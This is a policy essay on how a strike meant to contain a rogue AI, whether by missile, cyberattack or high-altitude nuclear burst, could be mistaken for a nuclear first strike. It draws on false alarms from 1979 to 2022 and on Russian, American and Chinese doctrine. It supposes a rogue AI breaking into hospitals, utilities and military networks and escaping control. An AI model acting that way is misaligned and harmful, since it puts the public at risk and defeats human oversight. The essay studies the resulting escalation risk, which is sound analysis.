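Having both satellites and radars helps a state rule out false alarms, but it helps much less in judging the purpose of a real missile. If an American missile were heading for a Chinese data centre, Chinese satellites would correctly detect the launch and Chinese radars would correctly confirm it. Each check would make the officers more confident, and rightly so, that an attack was under way.

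Neither satellites nor radars can identify a missile's warhead. Satellites measure the brightness and movement of the exhaust. Radars measure the missile's position and speed, which computers can use to predict where it will land. A conventional warhead and a nuclear one can follow the same path, so officers can only infer which kind a missile carries from what they already know about that type of missile and the base that fired it.

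The evidence improves after an explosion. US GPS satellites carry instruments that detect nuclear detonations anywhere in the world, so the United States could quickly confirm a HEMP burst. But the acting state wouldn't be disputing that the burst had happened. The explosions could also degrade other information, since Hays lists radio blackout zones and disturbed signals among the effects that nuclear command and control must cope with. An observing state might therefore know that somebody had used nuclear weapons but be unable to tell whether more missiles were coming.

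Blackouts and network failures fall outside the missile-warning system. Power companies, network operators and intelligence agencies investigate them, which takes hours or days. Until they finish, an unexplained outage mostly affects how officers interpret everything else they see. In Hays's scenario, American nuclear forces are already on edge after months of cyberattacks and disrupted infrastructure when satellites detect an ambiguous heat signal.

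Suppose a set of signals is 100 times more likely to appear if a first strike is under way than if it isn't. On a quiet day, when officials put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, the signals would raise it to about 1%. If a crisis had already raised their estimate to 1 in 20, the same signals would raise it to about 84%. A loss of control over an AI would tend to produce such a crisis. A rogue AI that had spent weeks breaking into hospitals, utilities and government networks would look much like a hostile state preparing to attack, so the observing state might be expecting an attack before the acting state had done anything.

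### Which warhead, which country, which target

An officer who accepts that a missile is real still has to work out what it carries, where it is going and what it will hit there. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has studied mistakes of all three kinds, which he calls warhead, destination and target ambiguity.

*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) examines how a state could mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative). Acton argues that this confusion may be more dangerous before launch than in the minutes after it, which had worried most writers, because before launch it can last for days and give a frightened state time to act on it. China, Russia and the United States all have aircraft that can carry either kind of weapon, and if any of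 them moved these aircraft during a crisis, a rival would have to guess why.

A state may mistakenly conclude that an aircraft is carrying nuclear weapons even when the aircraft is unable to carry them. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near Korea as a show of conventional strength. The B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994, and the Air Force had since modified it so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. North Korea still described one of the exercises as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". Acton acknowledges that it may have been exaggerating for effect. But he finds that when analysts cannot reach a firm conclusion, leaders may assume the weapons are nuclear, as American leaders did with two types of Soviet aircraft during the Cuban missile crisis. A state planning a containment strike would also have to prepare its bombers or missiles, and its rival might watch the preparations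 for hours before receiving any explanation.

Two changes since 2020 have made warhead ambiguity more serious. Acton wrote in 2020 that only the United States and Russia could start a nuclear response before incoming weapons exploded, but China now seems to be developing that ability. He also recommended that the three powers agree not to acquire intercontinental missiles that could be either conventional or nuclear. But Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military, lists a conventionally armed version of China's DF-27, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, as already in service. Until recently, an American officer could assume that any intercontinental missile was nuclear. He would now have some reason to doubt it, which might prevent a nuclear reply to a conventional strike or might make a nuclear strike slightly harder to recognise.

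Acton discusses destination and target ambiguity in his work on conventional prompt global strike, the American plan for non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets very quickly. Destination ambiguity arises when a state sees a missile and wrongly believes that it is the one under attack. The shortest route from the missile fields of North Dakota to a data centre in Dubai crosses the Arctic and then western Russia. Russian officers would see a missile coming towards them for many minutes, and they might not have radar data good enough to show that it would fly past until they had little time left.

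In target ambiguity, a weapon really is heading for the observing state, whose officers may think it is aimed at their nuclear forces when it is aimed at something nearby, such as a data centre built near the silos. An explanation could reduce this kind of ambiguity more easily than the other two, because the acting state could name the building in advance and the observing state could then use radar to check whether the missile was on course for it. But naming the building would also give its owner a chance to defend it, and a rogue AI running inside might learn of the warning too.

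### When one strike damages two systems

A missile that hits only its declared target can still weaken the observing state's nuclear forces if nuclear and non-nuclear systems share sites, networks or satellites, a condition called entanglement. Hays gives the example of AEHF, a group of American communication satellites. The United States certifies them to carry nuclear orders, but the military uses them mainly for ordinary messages. An enemy that jammed them to disrupt a conventional operation would also interfere with a link to America's nuclear forces.

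Something similar could happen on the ground if an early-warning radar drew its power from the same substation as a large data centre. This arrangement is hypothetical, but nobody planning a strike from abroad could be sure of ruling it out. The acting state might destroy the substation because that seemed gentler than bombing the data centre. This would shut down the data centre, and also the radar until its generators started. For those minutes the observing state would be without one of its two kinds of sensor, just after an explosion on its territory. Its officers would have to consider that the radar was the real target and the data centre an excuse, though the acting state may not have known that they shared a power supply.

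Acton argues more broadly that this can happen even if nobody misjudges the value of the target. In a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have good military reasons to attack the communication and warning systems that serve both the other's nuclear and conventional forces, and these attacks would gradually weaken nuclear command and control. The same applies to a containment strike, because the computers and links most useful to a rogue AI are likely to be useful to a military too.

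### What research on cyberattacks adds

If the acting state used software instead of missiles, the observing state would have no missile flight time to limit its decision, and it might think it had longer to decide. Scholars disagree about whether this makes cyberattacks safer. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, sorts the pessimists' fears by how nuclear use might come about. A state that thinks it is about to lose control of its weapons may use them deliberately while it still can. A state that can no longer see what is happening may mistake a limited attack for the start of a nuclear one and escalate. A state that puts its forces on high alert because it fears hackers makes an accident more likely.

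The optimists have more data. Studies of many past cyberattacks, along with war games and survey experiments, have not found that cyberattacks tend to make crises more violent. People seem to react less strongly to damaged computers than to explosions. But this evidence comes from attacks by governments that mostly wanted to stay below the threshold of war. Some past attacks, such as the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, did spread by themselves, but neither worm had to outwit an opponent that kept adapting, as Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would.

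The article tries to reconcile the two camps by looking at the shape of a country's networks. A centralised network, with a few large hubs and few routes between them, is efficient and easy to control, but one successful attack can bring down much of it. A dispersed network, with many small hubs and spare routes, survives better. The author combines this with whether nuclear and conventional systems share the network:

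| | Few large hubs | Many small hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems share the network | Greatest chance of escalation by mistake | Greatest chance of accidental use |
| Nuclear systems have their own network | Greatest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

These hypotheses are untested, but they suggest that the acting state's intentions matter less than how the disrupted country's networks are arranged. If defenders found a hunter program in a separate, well-guarded nuclear network, they would reasonably conclude that someone had put it there deliberately, because getting it in would have taken great effort. In a shared network, it might have spread there by accident. That would be easier to forgive, but the defenders would have to establish it using computers they no longer trusted. The article ranks attacks that undermine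 trust in data as the most dangerous for escalation. A program able to hide from a clever AI could presumably also hide from a system administrator, so any containment tool good enough to work might create that kind of distrust even if it altered no warning messages.

### What Russia, the United States and China have declared

Governments publish some of the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons, partly to deter attacks and partly to reassure others. Russia's are the most specific. Vladimir Putin approved the current version on 19 November 2024, and the official English text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Five events make nuclear use possible:

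- Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to attack its territory or an ally's.
- An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against that territory, or against Russian forces or facilities abroad.
- An enemy's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.
- Conventional aggression critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
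- Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have launched on a massive scale and are crossing its border.

Every item concerns an act or its effects, not the attacker's motive. The fourth is looser than the 2020 version, which required a threat to "the very existence of the state", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* points out. Yulia Savenko (2026), in a Russian article whose title translates as *Russia Has Widened the Terms of Its Nuclear Doctrine*, adds that the public text contains no numerical scale for judging when a threat is critical. The president makes the decision.

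Specialists differ on how seriously to take the document. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, argues that the document's publication was another attempt to frighten NATO countries out of helping Ukraine and did not make nuclear use in that war more likely. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, finds that doctrine has also restrained Russia. After Moscow's threats in 2022 met with almost universal disapproval, Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and pointed to the conditions they had already published. A state planning a containment strike might find that somewhat reassuring, if its strike didn't meet one of those conditions.

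The United States is deliberately vaguer. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reports that the Trump administration decided against a formal nuclear posture review, where new administrations usually set out their policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that he thought the first Trump term's declared policy was "very good". That policy, from 2018, allows nuclear use in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The 2018 review's examples included attacks on civilian infrastructure, nuclear command and control, and warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 version narrowed the language but kept the idea. Colby and the head of Strategic Command confirmed in August 2026 that declared policy would not change, according to Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons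 Push*. They are also reviewing the more detailed guidance on how to use the weapons, but Colby said at a conference in Omaha that the public will not see the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

China's declared policy is the simplest. *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), a briefing book of official statements from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, still prints the wording of July 2019, in which China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". China's forces are changing more than its stated policy. The Pentagon's report describes the quick satellite warning already mentioned and a test in December 2024 in which China fired several long-range missiles in rapid succession, as it would need to do to launch from silos under attack. These are an adversary's assessments. China could also build such a force and still keep its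 promise, as long as it never fired on a false warning.

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on a "peace declaration" reaffirming that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). Four days later, Sanders (2026) reported in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* that the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev had claimed NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. Medvedev often says such things and has limited direct power.

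### Three containment strikes under the three policies

Whether a conventional strike on a single data centre would meet the Russian decree's conditions depends heavily on the weapon. A ballistic missile on its way to Russian territory meets the first condition whatever its warhead or target, and the text sets no minimum number of missiles. A handful of drones would not amount to a massive launch, and losing one data centre would hardly threaten Russia's sovereignty. The infrastructure condition would apply only if the building also supported Russia's nuclear forces, and outsiders may not know whether it does. This reading fits the drone raids that hit Yandex in October 2026, which Russia treated as part of an ordinary war.

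The United States would probably not treat the loss of one data centre as a strategic attack, but it might treat a strike on a campus holding a large share of the country's AI computing as one, particularly under the 2018 wording. China's pledge rules out a nuclear response to any conventional strike. However, the pledge offers protection only while Chinese officers believe the strike is conventional, and they might doubt this if a missile were approaching the silo fields at Yumen or Hami.

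An internet disruption fits none of the policies neatly, because their drafters were thinking about weapons. The closest match is Russia's infrastructure condition, which Moscow could invoke if the disruption reached networks that its nuclear forces rely on. The bar is low, since the wording covers actions "affecting" such infrastructure. Washington could call a long national outage a strategic attack on civilian infrastructure, and would be much likelier to do so if warning or command links also failed. Beijing's pledge would again forbid a nuclear response. Officials in all three capitals would probably have hours or days to think, since no missile would be in the air. The danger would come from a missile-launch warning during the outage, when officials would already be alarmed and have fewer ways to check it.

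A HEMP burst is a use of nuclear weapons, and it is the case on which the policies differ least. A missile launched to produce one over Russia would meet Russia's first condition in flight and the second when its warhead exploded, and the effects could easily meet the third. Russia is unlikely to delay its response over the legal question of whether an explosion in space counts as an attack on its territory. The United States would not need to invoke its clause about non-nuclear attacks. China's no-first-use pledge would no longer apply, because another state would already have used a nuclear weapon.

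A burst that the acting state sets off above its own country is harder to judge. No other state has been attacked, so formally China's pledge still applies and Russia's conditions are probably not met. But the pulse might cross a border, and Chinese and Russian officers would see the missiles rise before they could know where the warheads would explode. For some minutes, the version of the strike that other states could most easily tolerate would look much like an attack on China or Russia.

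These policies permit a leader to act but do not oblige one to, and the people making the decision would probably not be reading the text.

### Retaliation after correct recognition

Suppose the observing state's analysts correctly conclude within an hour that the explosion on its soil was a containment strike, and its leaders believe them. The leaders would then see almost no chance of a first strike and little reason to launch on warning, but they might still decide to retaliate.

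The struck state's best reason to punish even a genuine containment strike is that the next attacker might disguise an ordinary attack as containment if this one went unpunished. The state cannot count on recognizing every disguise in time, so it may prefer to punish all such strikes. Similarly, legal systems sometimes hold people liable for harm regardless of intent because intent is too hard to prove. The policy punishes an honest attacker who may have saved everyone from a rogue AI, but it is coherent, and a leader who had publicly listed the acts that would justify a response would find it easy to defend at home.

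The struck state's leaders would also weigh what they had lost against what they had gained. If the AI really had threatened everyone, destroying it benefited their state too, and that ought to soften their response somewhat, though less if they thought they could have switched the AI off themselves.

Russia's record so far suggests restraint. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones successfully attacked part of its strategic forces. That came close to one of Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons, an attack that would disrupt its nuclear response, but Russia did not use them. Putin had said in an interview the month before, as Savenko recounts, that there had been no need for nuclear weapons, and in October 2026 he urged everyone to avoid using them. Even Medvedev, in the article that Sanders reported, wrote that Russia weighs the actual damage against the response. But Russia could hold back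 against Ukraine without leaving itself open to a nuclear attack. Against the United States or China, Moscow would risk more by retaliating, and perhaps also by appearing weak.

A proportionate response would be non-nuclear, such as a cyberattack or a strike on a similar data centre in the acting state. American planners also want options between a non-nuclear response and a full-scale nuclear one. Colby told the Omaha conference that he was looking for limited nuclear options that could manage escalation without starting "an inexorable spiral". Whichever response a struck government chose, its rival would have to judge, in the same few minutes and with the same satellites and radars, whether the response was as limited as intended.

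## What past false alarms and stray missiles show

No government has had to interpret a containment strike, but several have had to decide quickly, from wrong or incomplete evidence, whether they or an ally were under attack. Seven such episodes between 1979 and 2022 are documented well enough to compare. In three, warning equipment showed missiles that did not exist; in two, officers watched something real but harmless; and in the other two, a missile came down in another country.

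### Attacks that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum that a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. The memorandum is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a covering note by a White House military assistant. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began alerting others, as they should have. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. They ruled the warning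 false in less than six minutes.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that the simulation behind this alarm was part of a test of new computers and that nobody knows how it reached the live display. It calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. The United States could not fully explain a fault in its own headquarters after months of work, and a state that had lost control of an AI might have to explain something much stranger to a rival within an hour.

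Accounts of the American response differ. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) wrote that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event, though he had a reason to be reassuring. The best-known story about these alarms is just as uncertain. In it, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning, heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980.

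No message from Moscow helped to settle the alarm, and the exchange that followed went badly. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". William Odom, who had written the covering note, dismissed the letter in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, asked in a memo released by the State Department (1979) whether Americans would not worry about a similar Soviet alert. He lost the argument, and Washington's reply on 4 December called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

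The alarms of June 1980 had a simpler cause. A faulty chip, worth 46 cents, was randomly replacing zeros with 2s in messages that NORAD sent continuously to test its lines. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), in less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes, its screens added 2,020 missiles reported by the northern radars. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles. NORAD's own screens showed none.

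The alert lasted 32 minutes, but *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater's 1980 report to the Senate, found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No satellite or radar had detected a missile, the reported numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different headquarters were receiving data showing different attacks. Engineers reproduced the fault on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

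The senators also asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that came after a run of false data. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. A rogue AI that had broken into military networks could produce plenty of false data before anyone launched a containment strike. By then, officers in the observing state might distrust their screens enough to dismiss a real missile, or be frightened enough to believe everything.

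In the Soviet case, the satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked these warnings. He judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites, which had only just entered service, so he reported a false alarm. Ground radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, but they showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, which could happen near the equinox when the sun, the satellite and the American missile field in Montana lined up.

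Petrov, as one duty officer, probably had less power to prevent a nuclear war than popular accounts and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggest. The Brookings piece suggests that a different officer might have taken the five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, and that a retaliatory strike could have followed. But several headquarters stood between Petrov's bunker and the leadership, and Soviet forces at the time expected to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The General Staff also accepted his judgement at once. Still, nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the warning. By his own account, investigators later tried to make him the scapegoat, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to question warnings.

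### Real events with harmless explanations

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In the script, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led to chemical attacks, then limited nuclear strikes and finally an all-out nuclear attack. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real first strike.

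Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, gave the most alarming evidence. He recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow, on 8 or 9 November, reporting an alert at American bases. In 1990 a board that advised the US president on intelligence studied the episode, and its report stayed secret until 2015. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents which, in its view, confirm that senior figures in the Soviet military, intelligence services and Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a first strike under cover of the exercise.

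Simon Miles, a historian who worked in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, argues the opposite in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He shows that the East German military knew the script in advance and told its leaders that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet listeners monitored the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order. Some Warsaw Pact forces raised their alert level but lowered it on 9 November, when the exercise turned nuclear and a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business.

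Miles has the better evidence on whether Soviet leaders came close to striking first. It isn't conclusive, because many Russian files remain closed and retired Soviet generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. But even the 1990 report described the depth of Soviet concern as hard to gauge. The simplest reading is that Soviet leaders feared American intentions in the early 1980s, but this exercise did not turn that fear into a crisis.

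If Miles is right, the Warsaw Pact's own inside information prevented a misreading. NATO held the exercise every year, and the Warsaw Pact had watched earlier ones, read the script and placed a spy inside NATO. NATO helped a little by keeping President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise, to show that it was only a rehearsal. In a containment strike, a rival would have no earlier strikes to compare it with, and the acting state would be trying hard to keep its plans secret.

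In the early 1980s the KGB began a project, known as RYaN, to detect preparations for a surprise attack by using a computer to combine many small signs. The signs included unusually full car parks at government offices, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that its designers did not settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986. A government fighting a rogue AI would also call officials away from dinners and fill its car parks at night. A modern system built on the same idea might flag this as preparation for war days before the government did anything to a data centre.

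On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Norway's northwest coast to study the northern lights. The scare began at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident* (2022). Officers there saw a large object climbing fast, and many accounts say they suspected an American submarine-launched missile, perhaps one meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before the main attack. According to a history by US European Command, Russia put nuclear forces on alert and an aide brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The tension lasted a few minutes, until it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

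In this case Norway had truthfully explained the launch in advance, but the explanation was useless because it never reached the officers watching the radar. According to Defensionem's *1995*, an account on a military website, Russia's civilian authorities knew about the launch but nobody had told the military.

People disagree about how dangerous this was. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), former CIA official Peter Pry called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", since no leader had ever before opened such a briefcase because of an apparent threat. Russia Matters reports that Pavel Podvig and other specialists on Russia's nuclear forces think people have seriously exaggerated the danger. The sceptics are probably closer to the truth. Relations between Russia and the United States were fairly good, there was only one rocket, and bringing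 the president his briefcase is a procedural step that doesn't show he thought about using it. But the incident does show that a single missile can be enough to trigger an alert that reaches the president, even in a quiet year.

American officers had faced a similar problem in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible impact area seemed to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers needed to know where that missile was going, because it was real and a second sensor could not have dispelled the alarm by detecting nothing.

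### Missiles that landed

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, where it came down near the city of Mian Channu. *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, records some property damage and no deaths. Pakistan did not fire back. It condemned the incident but did not publicly threaten to retaliate, according to Gluck's *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (2022).

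India and Pakistan have a military hotline for this kind of event, but India never used it, according to several media reports cited by South Asian Voices. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next evening. Pakistan had the wreckage of the missile for about two days before India explained publicly what had happened. India's defence ministry admitted to an accidental firing only after Pakistan had protested, and blamed a "technical malfunction" (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). An Indian source told the press that India had informed Pakistan earlier, but the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, says that no official Indian statement mentioned this and that Pakistani officials denied it.

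The first explanation, when it came, was wrong. Kadidal's *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* reports that by August an Indian inquiry had found human error and the air force had dismissed three officers. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* reports that the air force told an Indian court in 2024 that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached. India's government also told the court that the launch could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

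None of this convinced everyone in Pakistan. Its government had called India's response inadequate and demanded a joint investigation. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research centre after India's court reply, still ruled out an accident. It can't have helped that India first blamed a machine and then its crew, although the second account was probably closer to the truth. A state that had just attacked a rogue AI would probably make a similar mistake, because it would send its first message before its engineers understood what the AI had done.

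But Pakistan had already held back before it received any explanation. One missile had arrived, no warhead had exploded, nothing important was damaged and no second missile followed. Fakhar (2022), in *BrahMos misadventure*, praises Pakistan for taking time to assess the situation before going public. Pakistan could take that time because waiting did it almost no harm.

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing a large number of missiles at Ukraine, a missile fell on Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Early news reports blamed Russia, and a Russian attack on Poland could have brought in the rest of NATO, including three nuclear-armed states. Within hours President Joe Biden said that the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Polish and NATO leaders said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, though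 Ukraine's president at first denied this. America's most senior general tried to telephone his Russian counterpart but could not reach him, and NATO's own tracking data and the wreckage were enough to settle whose missile it was.

### What made it easier to hold back

Discussions of these incidents tend to mention the same few helpful conditions, which did not all matter equally: a small number of missiles, no political crisis, a second sensor, enough time and a sceptical officer.

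The small number of missiles reassured Petrov, and it probably reassured Yeltsin and the Pakistanis too. But American screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles in 1979 and 1980, and officers still dismissed them within minutes. Political calm helped in 1995 but was missing in 1983. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American false alarms could have been much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political dispute. Nobody can test that, but it's plausible, because frightened officers would have been more willing to launch bombers.

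Checking a warning against a second source of evidence has the best record for correcting mistakes. In 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars settled the matter by contradicting the computers. In 1983, if Petrov had judged the alarm real, radars showing no missiles would have corrected him, provided his superiors had waited for them. NATO's radar tracks provided the second source for the missile that landed in Poland.

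A false alarm on 3 October 1979 shows the value of time, because it left officials only minutes to respond. A radar mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he told Brzezinski the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports a panellist's view that the slowness of diplomacy and other human channels can itself calm a crisis.

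Scepticism mattered too, but it did not depend only on unusual individuals like Petrov. Hart and Goldwater counted the conference calls that American officers held to assess possible threats to North America. There were 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or

78 + 69 = 147

in eighteen months, which is about eight a month. Only four alarms in that period went up to the next level, and none led to the missile attack conference that would have included the president. An officer who had sat through dozens of these calls had good reason to expect that the next alarm would be false as well. No officer has any such experience of containment strikes.

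### How far the comparison holds

The false alarms faded because there were no missiles to detect. Suppose an officer thinks an attack and a computer fault are equally likely, and the satellites would detect a real mass launch 99 times out of 100. If they detect nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to about 1%. Now suppose the officer thinks a first strike and a containment strike by missile are equally likely. The satellites would detect a launch in either case, so the chance of a first strike would stay at 50%.

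The BrahMos launch is the closest case, because a weapon crossed a border between nuclear-armed rivals and did damage. But a containment strike would be deliberate and do far more harm. India could say that it had not meant to fire, dismiss the officers responsible and promise more care. A state that had bombed a data centre would have to justify the attack, perhaps while warning that it might have to bomb another. Pakistan was reassured because nothing followed the first missile, and a second containment strike would remove that reassurance.

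Przewodów is closer to a containment strike in another way, because people died. But the investigation there eased the alarm by clearing Russia, the country NATO feared, whereas a good investigation after a containment strike would confirm that the feared country had done it.

| Case | What observers saw | How long they were in doubt | What settled it | Messages between governments | Would the same thing help after a containment strike? |
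|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | A mass attack on screens | Under six minutes | Satellites and radars detected nothing | None until five days later | Not if a real missile was flying |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Up to thousands of missiles, with different numbers on different screens | Minutes, though the alert lasted 32 | No detections, and screens that disagreed | None during the alarm | Not if a real missile was flying |
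| Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983 | Five missile launches | Minutes | Petrov's judgement, then silent radars | None | The small number would help if the strike was small; the radars would not |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | A rehearsal of nuclear release | Days at most, if leaders seriously doubted it at all | A known script, a spy and intercepted signals | None that mattered | Only if the rival had inside information |
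| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One large rocket | A few minutes | It was heading away from Russia | A notice sent beforehand, which missed the military | Yes, for a state that the missile would pass by; no, for the one it would hit |
| BrahMos, March 2022 | One missile and some damage | About two days | Nothing followed, and India admitted the launch | Hotline reportedly unused | Partly, for a single conventional strike that killed few people |
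| Przewodów, November 2022 | An explosion and two deaths | About a day | Tracking data and wreckage | Allies talked; an American call to Moscow failed | It would identify the attacker but not the purpose |

The comparison is more encouraging for containment that doesn't use missiles. If the acting state shut down a network or cut a region's power, the observing state's satellites and radars would detect no missiles, just as they detected none in 1979. The blackout would still need an explanation, but officers could rule out within minutes that a missile attack was in progress. They could do so only if their warning system still worked and they trusted it, so an acting state has a strong reason to keep its hunting programs away from a rival's military networks.

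At the other extreme, a large HEMP salvo would not offer the reassurance that Petrov found in a small number of missiles, and every sensor would confirm that the missiles were real. Even a single HEMP burst might look like the blinding shot that Russian officers reportedly feared in 1995.

### Only the good endings are on record

All seven of these incidents ended without nuclear war, as did every other known false alarm. But seven good outcomes are weak evidence that the safeguards work. If each incident had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, all seven would still have ended well about 48% of the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Even with a 35% chance each time, all seven would have ended well about one time in twenty.

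A longer list of incidents doesn't necessarily give a better estimate, because the result depends on which incidents count as tests of the system. None of the 147 American threat conferences came near to causing a war, so counting them all makes the failure rate look very low. But most of them were probably routine, and handling routine alerts safely is little evidence of how the system would handle a harder case.

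The list of incidents is also subject to survivorship bias. If one of them had led to a full-scale nuclear war, far fewer historians would be left to study the others, and perhaps none would have access to an archive. People who can look back calmly at the Cold War will therefore find that it ended without such a war, whether their country was well protected or very lucky. The record still has some value, because some historians would probably survive a smaller nuclear exchange and write about it, so the absence of one is informative. But the record can't be used to estimate the rate of failure.

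The surviving record may be unrepresentative in other ways too. Governments hide embarrassing alarms. The public did not learn until 2012 that a third false alert, on 28 May 1980, had preceded the two in June. It lasted only six seconds, but nobody outside government can say how many longer ones remain secret, particularly in Russia and China. But frightening stories attract more attention than dull ones, and Miles complains that books and television kept repeating the Able Archer scare without evidence from the Soviet side. He adds that there are so few such cases that correcting one changes the whole picture.

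One misreading from the same period did end badly, though it involved no nuclear weapons. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officers were convinced it was spying. That month Vladimir Kryuchkov, then the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told Erich Mielke, the chief of East Germany's Stasi, that they would not have fired if they had known it was a passenger plane, but that "everything pointed in the other direction".

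## Why a warning may not be believed, and what makes it credible

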